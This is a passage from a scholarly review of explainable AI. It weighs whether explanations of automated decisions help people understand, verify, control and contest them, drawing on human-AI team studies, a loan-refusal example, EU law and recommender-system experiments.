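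An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the system reached its answer. Much research on explainable AI aims at faithfulness, but Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision. A mathematician may guess a result by instinct and construct a proof afterwards. The proof does not show how she found the result, but anyone who can follow it can see that the result is true. Conversely, the full list of numerical weights in a large statistical model describes its workings exactly, but nobody can use it to tell whether a particular prediction is correct. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help people debug and audit systems and may teach regular users what a system is good at.

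Someone can therefore understand what a system decided, and why, without being able to make a better decision. This gap between functions becomes a trade-off only if the reason also makes people worse at judging the answer. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in the advice, sometimes regardless of its quality. A 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative.

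Legibility still matters on this view, because people have to be able to read the evidence to check it. The written directions and the highlighted line gave the same route, but only the line reduced overreliance. Making the evidence more legible therefore made it easier to verify, so there was no trade-off between the two.

Fok and Weld's case against faithfulness applies only when an explanation is used to check a recommendation. When a platform tells a user why it showed her a post, it is making a claim about how it chose that post, and she has no recommended answer to verify. An unfaithful reason would therefore be false, even if it convinced her.

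### Decisions with no answer to check

Many decisions have no equivalent of the drawn route. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one will repay and the other will default, so nothing in the files can prove who will repay. Fok and Weld accept this, and borrow a distinction from research on human groups between problems whose answers can be proved and matters of judgement, whose answers can't. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found that a group solving a mathematical puzzle needs only one member with the right answer, provided that the others can recognise a correct solution. If Fok and Weld are right, better explanations will do little for decisions that rest on judgement, including many that people most want explained.

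Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only where the explanation directly reveals the right answer, and that explanations can help in other ways. Their argument begins with an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of the facts of a case. The system computes its explanation from those facts and its own prediction, so the explanation cannot contain any further information about the answer. If *R* is the best expected score that someone can achieve with certain information, *X* stands for the facts, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation, then

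*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An explanation can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal, for instance by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked, and it can do that without proving anything.

To test this approach, Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-analysed two earlier studies. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, although no highlighted word can prove that a review is fake. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than about two points. The researchers attribute the difference to how well people did unaided: participants were poor at spotting deception, so they had a lot to gain, whereas the explanations of product reviews added little to what people had already worked out.

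The hotel-review experiment is a fairly weak counterexample to the claim that an explanation must be checkable to improve a decision. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by about 7 points, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words the system chose. Fok and Weld also list this experiment among the 21 that failed to produce complementary performance, so an explanation can make people more accurate while the person and system together still do worse than the system alone.

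The two positions differ less than they seem to. The route through a maze adds no information beyond the maze itself, so an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from being shown it. It helps real people because they cannot take in a large maze at a glance.

### Results from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference. This agrees with Fok and Weld's claim that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, but it does not test their reason for it, because the comparison does not separate explanations people could check from those they could not.

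In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to collect results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better partner working alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat that finding as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. We would also expect the same result if explanations simply persuaded people to take good advice more often.

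In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. If the system is right 80% of the time, these figures imply a gain of about 3.8 percentage points from correct advice and a loss of about 0.5 from wrong advice. People would then make better decisions overall without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The claim that an explanation helps only if it can be checked is therefore too strong if helping means raising accuracy. It may still hold if helping means complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone.

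People may also learn when to trust a system without checking each answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, recording whether participants found out the correct answer after each decision. With explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

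If feedback does matter, an explanation that proves nothing on its own could still help someone who sees many cases and learns which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results might learn this way. The lake photographer's followers probably could not, because nobody tells them afterwards which pictures labelled "AI-generated" were real.

All of this evidence is about people who receive advice and then make a decision, and Fok and Weld limit their theory to them. A person who was refused a loan, by contrast, has no recommendation to accept or reject, and nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan. She needs to know why the lender actually refused her, so a faithful explanation may matter more to her than to the loan officer.

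## The view that affected people must be able to challenge a decision

When a lender refuses a woman a loan, she may want someone to review the decision and reverse it if it was wrong. Many lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists think she should be able to get this, and that an explanation alone cannot provide it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why the decision went against her, but she cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it.

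Most of this literature describes a function gap. Some of it also claims that there is a trade-off, because certain explanations make people less likely to challenge a decision.

### What a challenge needs

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, collected proposals for contestable systems from research published between 2016 and 2021. Stewart sorted the ways in which challenges break down. Between them, they suggest that a person needs:

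- notice of the decision, and of her right to contest it;
- the ground of the decision;
- the rule that the decision-maker applied;
- the evidence that the decision-maker used, including the data about her;
- a way to submit evidence of her own;
- a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision;
- a reply that deals with her argument.

A challenge can fail if any one of these is missing. Stewart's examples include a platform that reports when it removed a post but offers no appeal, and a credit bureau that admits a mistake without correcting its record. Some of these also depend on what the decision-maker recorded earlier. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest an unrecorded rule or input, although keeping a record does not create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

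Organisations can easily provide human review and an exchange of arguments in name only. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a human reviewer who sees only what the system saw, or who has no authority to change the result, is a poor safeguard. They also expect the two sides to discuss the particular case, so a standard letter repeating the original reason would not be enough.

### One refusal and three letters

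Suppose the lender's file shows that the woman owes €9,000, but she owes only €5,000 and the other €4,000 is the debt of someone with the same name. The lender's model would have approved her if her debts had been €6,000 or less and everything else in her file had stayed the same. The lender therefore refused someone it would have accepted on the correct facts.

It could explain the refusal with a *feature list*: "The main factors were your existing debts and your short credit history." This is legible and true, though incomplete. She does have debts, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

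The lender could instead send a *counterfactual explanation*, which identifies a change that would have led to a different result: "You would have been approved if your debts had been €3,000 lower." The applicant still cannot see the mistake. If the lender had described the same change as "if your debts had been €6,000 or less", she would have spotted the mistake at once, because she owes less than that, and this would have helped her contest the decision.

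A *reasoned justification* would give the lender's reasons for thinking the refusal was right: "We lend only where we estimate at least an 80% chance of repayment. We put yours at 74%, mainly because the credit bureau lists debts of €5,000 and €4,000 in your name." She recognises only the €5,000 debt, so she knows to dispute the other.

| What she needs | Feature list | Counterfactual | Reasoned justification |
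|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ground | In part | In part | Yes |
| Rule applied | No | One way to pass | Yes |
| Evidence used | Type of data only | Depends on the wording | Yes |
| Way to submit counter-evidence | No | No | No |
| Reviewer with power to reverse | No | No | No |
| Reply | No | No | No |

The justification works well partly because this lender wrote a good one. If the lender had cited only "our lending policy", the justification would have helped her no more than the feature list. None of the letters provides the last three items, which require staff, a procedure and a willingness to change the result. The lender can use a letter to tell her where to appeal, but only if it has set up an appeals process.

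### Explanation and justification

In *Beyond explainability* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explanations are not enough to make an algorithmic decision system legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. They see explanations and justifications as different in kind. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) develops the same distinction, in which an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons for accepting it.

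A lender might accurately explain that its model marked an applicant down for her postcode. To justify the refusal, it would also have to show that using postcodes this way is acceptable, which more detail about the model cannot do. It needs a standard from outside the system, such as a law or a published lending policy. Without one, whatever the system does becomes the norm, a danger that Alfrink and colleagues also raise.

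Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than being able to inspect the algorithm's inner workings. That seems right for the woman with the false debt. But a lender can also write a persuasive justification for a bad decision. Justifications therefore still need to be verifiable, because she can test one only if it cites facts she can check.

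Henin and Le Métayer also built Algocate, a tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) find the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. Few lenders could do that for their own policies.

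Alfrink and colleagues argue that contestability has to be part of the system from the start. Their framework has five features: built-in safeguards, controls that let people correct or override a decision, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six working practices, including letting affected people argue about the choice of data and models before launch. They drew the framework from the literature and offered it for testing, so it is more a set of reasoned proposals than a proven design.

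Amsterdam's parking enforcement suggests how such a challenge might work. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and check whether drivers have paid. The city realised only after deployment that some drivers, such as those unloading at the kerb, might deserve an exemption. It then added a human check before each fine, and a website where drivers could see the photographs and object. A driver can use the website without knowing how the software reads a number plate, because the photographs show whether it was her car and what she was doing.

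Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about how explainability and contestability relate in the public sector. They distinguish descriptive from normative explanations, a distinction close to Henin and Le Métayer's. They also separate challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones. A justification might be enough for one person's complaint about her own file, but a group that suspects discrimination needs to compare many decisions. These are experts' views, and people who have been through an appeal might draw the distinctions differently. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest a decision depended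 heavily on help from officials and third parties.

### Advice that leaves the refusal standing

*Recourse* means telling people what to change to get a better result. In the four-function scheme, it is a kind of control. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse presupposes the decision was right, whereas a person who contests a decision thinks it may have been wrong.

The woman with the false debt shows how the first assumption can displace the second. She reads that her debts were €3,000 too high, so she saves up and pays off €3,000. Her file now shows €6,000 of debt, her remaining €2,000 plus the stranger's €4,000, and the lender approves her. The advice worked, but she has spent €3,000 to make up for a mistake that was not hers, and the false entry is still in her file, where the next lender can find it.

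Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* makes a broader version of this argument about governments. A counterfactual implies that something about the applicant caused the refusal, and so places responsibility on her. She can follow the advice or ignore it, but she can't question the decision because she learns too little about the reasons for it. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, such as by giving up alcohol or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual lets a person achieve more, but objects that it also gives the state more power over her.

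These arguments are about what people would reasonably do, and whether advice of this kind actually reduces challenges would have to be tested. A lender could send some refused applicants a bare refusal and others a refusal with advice, then count how many in each group dispute the decision, especially among those whose files contain a mistake. If fewer of the people given advice did so, that would be a trade-off between control and contestability. It could probably be avoided by sending the same advice with a copy of the data and a sentence inviting corrections.

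### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They leave aside challenges to the standards themselves, such as the argument that lenders should not base decisions on postcode.

The usual explanations do poorly on this test. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. If that is as absurd as it looks, the model must be wrong somewhere near her case. But almost every model is wrong somewhere, and the lender may still be right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three common types of explanation, including counterfactuals. Even when the applicant's intuitions are right, a conflict between them and the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case.

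They identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is evidence that the data were wrong, as with the false debt. If the lender trusts its model, and the model would approve the applicant on the correct figures, the lender has no good reason to stand by the refusal.

A person can also challenge a decision with evidence that the system never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her drafts and notes, and a photographer can produce her original file, without understanding the software. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, argues that the chance to challenge a decision may secure justice or fairness even where people cannot fully understand the system. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues instead that lay people cannot meaningfully contest a decision without understanding how the algorithm operates. The examples support Walmsley's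 view where the person has her own evidence, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know much more about how the system treats people.

The third kind is disagreement among models. A lender that builds a scoring model makes many arbitrary choices, and with slightly different ones it would have ended up with another model of about the same accuracy. These models can disagree about a particular applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the data about her are correct, the chance that a model drawn at random from this group decides her case wrongly satisfies

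P(wrong) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}.

"Wrong" here means different from what her data would warrant under the lender's own threshold. If six of ten equally good models refuse her and four approve her, at least four of the ten must be wrong, whichever answer is right, so the bound is 40%.

This disagreement among models is a strong reason to review the decision, but less clearly a reason to reverse it, because it doesn't show which models are mistaken. She could also find out about it only if the lender told her, and Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report it. The figure would not explain the decision, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that information about a model's uncertainty can help someone argue against a decision without explaining it.

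Stewart proposes that people should be able to gather evidence by testing the system themselves. In one example, a hiring system scores Maria, aged 58, at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She resubmits her application with her graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. With an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the employer would have chosen what to tell her, and could have pointed to a missing qualification instead.

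To see whether access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. Where claimants had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the success rate. Four claimants received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

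These figures do not show that access helps claimants win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily to claimants who already look convincing, as Stewart acknowledges. One researcher coded every case and, in borderline ones, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Strong cases were therefore more likely to end up in the group with access. The figure of 1 in 11 is also uncertain because 17 other cases without access were still under way.

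A US regulator won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after the pattern of results across applicants showed that its hiring software rejected older people, without anyone first having to explain the software. In six cases against online platforms, claimants had full access to evidence but lost because US law shields platforms from that kind of liability, so the evidence was of little use to them without a forum that could give them a remedy.

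### When the explaining party has something to lose

Fok and Weld's doctor and the company that sells her a diagnostic system both want the diagnosis to be right. But when a lender refuses an applicant, she may use whatever it tells her to challenge the decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that explanations a program generates after the decision are unsuitable for adversarial situations.

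Their argument depends on how much choice the lender has. In a complicated model, many features interact, and there is no mathematically unique way to divide the responsibility among them. The lender can therefore choose:

- the explanation method, since four standard methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction about the same person;
- the settings of that method;
- the model itself, since two models can agree on nearly every decision and still yield different explanations;
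- the people with whom the method compares the applicant, which in a constructed example was enough to shift almost all the weight from one feature to another.

Counterfactuals leave just as much room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. When they swapped one type of model for another, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals still worked.

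Suppose a lender rejects an applicant partly because of her postcode and partly because of her short credit history. If the lender would rather not discuss postcodes, it can truthfully tell her that a longer credit history would have got her the loan. She has no way of knowing about the many other explanations it could have given.

An outside examiner would have to query the model to check whether the explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing the model's decisions for men and women.

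If a model is complicated enough, there may be no single true reason for its decision, which complicates the idea that a refused applicant needs a faithful explanation above all. Bordt and colleagues warn that in the worst case an explanation can persuade people that a decision was objective or justified when it was not. That would be a trade-off, because the applicant would have been more willing to object without the explanation. Their experiments used data sets and models but no human participants, so they show that lenders can choose among explanations, but not how often lenders abuse this freedom or how often applicants are misled.

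The argument is also limited in the case of the woman with the false debt. There may be no single correct account of how much her debts influenced the model, but which debts the lender had on file is a matter of fact. The lender's discretion over reasons does not extend to the record of her data, or to a written policy it published in advance. Bordt and colleagues also expect simpler models, which people can read directly, to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

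### What European law provides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are permitted, Article 22 generally entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, but other articles require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) recounts how scholars disagreed for years over whether that phrase covered individual decisions or only the general workings of a system.

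Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened the applicant's position. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, the agency could have argued that it had made no decision.

The second judgment, in case C-203/22, followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court reasoned that people need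 this information to exercise their right to contest the decision.

The agency had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

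The Court therefore ties legibility firmly to contestability, but it also suggests that an explanation might be good enough if it told the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision and Bordt and colleagues consider too easy to choose selectively. The GDPR partly makes up for this weakness by giving people a separate right to a copy of their data, which the woman with the false debt could use to discover the stranger's €4,000. However, the judgment does not entitle her to test the model with different figures. Stewart complains that the right to contest has in practice produced only explanations.

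Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, where the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain from the organisation that used the system a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it includes no right to a review or a reversal. Of the seven items, it supplies the ground of the decision and perhaps the rule. The Act's high-risk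 list does not include ordinary social media feeds, so the article does not help a user who wants to know why a platform recommended a post.

### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Reviews take staff time, which grows with the number of decisions. A hypothetical lender that refuses 10,000 people a year and receives appeals from 5% of them would have 500 files to reopen. At the same rate, a platform that labels a million pictures a day would receive 50,000 appeals a day. Appealing also takes time and effort, and Alfrink and colleagues warn that a system which relies on appeals can shift the burden of finding mistakes onto individuals. They suggest letting third parties act for those individuals and letting groups complain together. Stewart answers the objection about cost by arguing that challenges reveal faults the organisation would otherwise miss. This is plausible for a wrong record that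 affects thousands of people, but less so for a one-off mistake over a small sum.

Companies also fear that people who know the rules will game them. For some rules this fear is misplaced, since an applicant who pays off her debts to meet a lender's limit becomes the safer borrower the lender wanted. The danger is greater in fraud detection, where a person who learns which signals raise suspicion can avoid them and continue the fraud. Stewart would allow each person 50 test queries, show them only scores and never the model's internals, and let only licensed representatives test fraud systems. The query limit seems easy to get around, since 1,000 refused applicants who pooled their results would have 50,000 queries between them. A regulator could not simply forbid pooling, because a group would also use it to uncover discrimination.

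Organisations can also game the tests. A company might recognise test queries and treat them more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties to deter this.

Trade secrecy is the easiest of the three objections to answer, because very little of what a challenger needs is secret. The woman with the false debt, for example, needs her own data, the lender's rule and someone to correct the record. If a dispute depends on the model's internals, a trusted third party can examine them in confidence, as Alfrink and colleagues suggest and the Court's procedure in C-203/22 allows. The applicant then has to rely on the third party's judgement, because she cannot see the evidence herself.

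Stewart answers all three objections by making the right stronger when the stakes are higher. People could directly test decisions about credit, jobs, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. For content moderation, they would have limited access or go through a representative. For recommendations and advertising, platforms would publish only aggregate information. Under this scheme, the photographer could presumably get some help in contesting the label on her lake picture, but a follower who asked why the picture appeared in his feed would have no individual right to test the answer.

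## The view that the functions support one another

A driver in Amsterdam who objects to a parking fine needs to know what the fine is for, and a photograph of her car helps her check the decision and dispute it. Cases like hers suggest the optimistic view that the four functions mostly improve together. Understanding a decision makes it easier to check, and checking it shows people what to change or challenge. On this view, a designer who improves one function but weakens another could probably have done better.

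Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice. They describe explanations as a possible starting point for better user control, which fits the view that the functions support one another. But they also report that researchers have no clear consensus on what a good explanation is, partly because people want explanations for different purposes. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films, books or posts, have studied whether one explanation can serve several purposes at once.

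### Seven aims and four functions

Their usual starting point is Tintarev and Masthoff's list of seven aims, which only partly matches the four functions:

| Aim | Definition | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Legibility |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Parts of control and contestability |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | None, though checking can contribute |
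| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | None |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | None |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | None |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | None |

Scrutability lets users correct a system's mistakes about them, which is only one kind of control. Suppose a man's son has been using his account on a film service, and the service wrongly infers that the man loves horror. He has some control if he can report the mistake and the service stops suggesting horror films. But if he really does watch horror every night and would like to stop, there is no mistake to report, so he needs a different kind of control.

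Scrutability is also not enough for contestability. The photographer whose lake picture got the "AI-generated" label could tell the platform that the label was wrong and never hear back. To contest it, she needs someone to review her complaint and correct the error.

The list has no equivalent of verifiability. Effectiveness comes closest, but people can make good decisions by following good advice they never check. Trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction are benefits a company might want from an explanation whether or not it is true. So when two of the seven aims agree or conflict, we have to ask whether either of them corresponds to a function. Tintarev and Masthoff warn in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) that the aims can be incompatible, and say that researchers should always state which one they are measuring.

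### Film recommendations written for a purpose

In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) measured all seven aims together. They asked 240 people to describe the films they liked and disliked. Then 702 paid online workers read these descriptions, chose a film for each person from a list of 20, and explained the choice in at least 100 characters, as if advising a friend on what to watch on a plane.

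Each writing task had one of the seven aims. For transparency, the worker had to show the reasoning behind the choice, and for persuasiveness, they had to try to convince the friend to watch the film. The workers wrote 7,340 explanations, and other workers voted for the best one for each person and aim.

Of the original 240 people, 107 gave usable ratings. Each rated explanations written for three of the aims, along with a neutral synopsis from a search engine. They rated every text on all seven aims, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"), and then rated reversed versions of the same statements as a check. Some people saw one film at a time, some saw lists of three, and 65 did both on separate occasions.

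All seven ratings had at least moderate positive correlations with one another. Five of them (persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency) were closely correlated. Transparency and scrutability were less closely correlated with those five and with each other.

The aim that the workers had been given made a difference, though often not the intended one. When people saw one film at a time, explanations written for transparency did well on every measure. They even scored higher for persuasiveness (3.13) than explanations written to persuade (2.86), and higher for trust than explanations written to gain trust:

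| Text | Trust, one film | Transparency, one film | Trust, three films | Transparency, three films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for transparency | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.92 | 3.12 |
| Written for trust | 2.76 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 3.20 |
| Written to persuade | 2.94 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
| Neutral synopsis | 3.24 | 2.76 | 3.26 | 3.00 |

When films are shown one at a time, replacing the synopsis with an explanation written for transparency would raise the transparency score by 0.44 and leave trust almost unchanged, as the optimistic view predicts. When three films are shown together, the same replacement would lower trust by 0.34, a statistically significant difference, and raise transparency by only 0.12, which could easily be chance. Balog and Radlinski found the one-film version better at detecting differences, but the drop in trust shows that the transparency texts' success did not extend to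 lists, which is how people usually see recommendations.

### What the ratings measure

Positive correlations support the optimistic view, but rating habits can also produce them. If Anna gives everything a 4 and Ben gives everything a 2, their pooled ratings of trust and transparency are perfectly correlated, even though neither saw any connection between the two.

A film's appeal could have a similar effect. People gave explanations much higher ratings when they liked the recommended film or wanted to see it. Balog and Radlinski therefore compared the correlations for films that people rated high and low, and found little difference. This makes it unlikely that the film's appeal accounts for the whole pattern, but it does not address differences between generous and severe raters.

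A more serious problem is that people were rating what a text seemed to let them do. The synopsis scored 2.98 for scrutability, close to "moderately", and its difference from the best score could have been due to chance. Yet every reader saw the same synopsis, which contained nothing about their tastes and gave them no way to send a correction, so it cannot have given them much real power to correct the system. It also scored 2.76 for transparency without giving any reason for the recommendation, though readers may have worked one out because the survey displayed a summary of their preferences above the film.

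The ratings are even weaker evidence about checking. No one had to check whether a worker's stated reason was the real one, or whether a film had the qualities the worker described. One worker recommended *The Lion King* to a lover of romantic comedies, mysteries and documentaries, saying that it combined all three. *The Lion King* is not a documentary, but a reader could find that explanation clear and rate it highly for transparency without noticing the error.

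Other researchers also distinguish what an explanation does from how it seems to users. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*, separate objective transparency, or how much a system reveals about its workings, from the transparency users perceive. They expect more detail to increase objective transparency but warn that it may reduce perceived transparency for people without the background to follow it. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) separates an explanation's correctness, or how well it matches the model, from users' satisfaction with it.

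Much of the favourable evidence is about perceptions. Hernandez Bocanegra found that letting people question a recommender system about its suggestions could make them see it as more transparent and trustworthy. Asking questions might also help people catch mistakes, but researchers would have to plant some mistakes to test this.

### When a liked explanation leads to a worse choice

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney published a way to measure more than whether people approve of an explanation. People saw an explanation of a book recommendation, with the title and author hidden, and estimated how much they would like the book. They then read about the book on Amazon and rated it again. If someone's rating fell from 5 to 3, the explanation had led them to overrate the book by two points.

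Explanations that showed how similar readers had rated a book led people to overestimate it. People made better estimates when the explanation listed keywords describing the book or named the books in their history that had influenced the recommendation. Bilgic and Mooney called this a contrast between promotion and satisfaction. By satisfaction they meant being happy with the book afterwards, rather than enjoying the explanation.

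The measure has limits. Reading a web page about a book is only a rough substitute for reading the book. Averaging can also hide large errors, since an explanation that oversells half the books and undersells the other half, each by two points, has an average error of zero. But the measure can reveal a failure that approval ratings miss, because people who overestimated a book had no reason to rate the explanation poorly at the time.

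Tintarev and Masthoff used a similar approach with films and cameras in their 2012 paper. People's estimates became less accurate when explanations were tailored to the features they cared about, although they may have been more satisfied with the explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff had expected the tailoring to help people choose.

These experiments are weaker evidence against the optimistic view than they first appear. In both, helping people make good decisions conflicted with pleasing them or selling to them. Neither satisfaction nor persuasiveness is one of the four functions, and a designer who cares about users need not preserve a persuasive effect that misleads them. But satisfaction was the rating that best predicted the other six in Balog and Radlinski's experiment, so a company could use it as a convenient summary of quality and choose explanations that make its users' decisions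 worse.

A more recent conflict also involves aims outside the four functions. *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?* (Zanon, da Rocha and Manzato, 2023) examines explanations that link a new film to one the user has already watched. A system could connect *Forrest Gump* to *Saving Private Ryan* because both are dramas, star Tom Hanks, or had the same costume designer, Joanna Johnston. In the user study, explanations based on common attributes such as "drama" were rated higher for transparency and trust, while those based on rarer attributes were rated higher for engagement and persuasiveness.

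Zanon and colleagues call this a trade-off, but it may be avoidable, since a longer sentence could mention both the genre and the costume designer. We also cannot tell from the ratings which attribute influenced the recommendation. The explanation methods they tested work separately from the recommender system and do not reveal its exact logic, so a familiar attribute could make people feel they understand a recommendation that the system made for other reasons.

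### Understanding the feed without being able to judge it

An experiment on Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts on the site's front page, measured effects closer to the four functions. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018, *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*) showed people different explanations of the feed and asked what they believed about it. Every explanation made people more aware of how the feed worked. The explanations also helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw, but were less useful for judging whether its output was correct or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently.

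Legibility therefore moved people closer to control, as the optimistic view predicts, but it did not give them control itself, since a person may learn from an explanation that she has very little control. To measure control, the researchers would have had to give people a goal, such as seeing more posts from close friends, and see whether they achieved it.

The weaker result for correctness is a function gap, since there is no sign that the explanations made anyone's judgement worse. The gap is understandable because the explanations were general accounts of how the feed worked, according to *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018). A general account is the same whether the system has ranked a particular post well or badly, so nobody can use it alone to find a mistake.

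It is also unclear what a correct feed would be. If a user wants news and Facebook ranks posts by how likely she is to comment on them, the feed can work as designed and still be wrong for her. She would need to know the standard to judge the output, much as a refused borrower needs to know the lender's policy. A better explanation could state the standard and show how it applied to one post. Rader and colleagues did not test such an explanation, but their results are compatible with the optimistic view if it would have closed the gap.

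### More detail can get in the way

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, give some reasons not to put everything on the screen, even though that would be the obvious design if the functions support one another. They built a tool called the E-meter, which estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. It uses the 600 words that best predicted mood in 6,249 short diary-like entries. Its estimates were off by almost 16 points out of 100 on average.

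The researchers recruited 100 people online to test two versions of the tool by writing about their experiences. One version showed only an overall gauge. The other also coloured each word green, orange or red as the person typed, according to its effect on the score. The colours made the system much easier to inspect because they reflected its actual calculation, which was a sum over words, and because people could compare the score with how they felt.

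People expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but after using both they no longer thought so. Their comments suggested that the constant feedback distracted them and undermined the rules of thumb they had formed about how the tool worked. Springer and Whittaker concluded from a second study that users may benefit from simpler feedback at first, partly because it hides potential errors.

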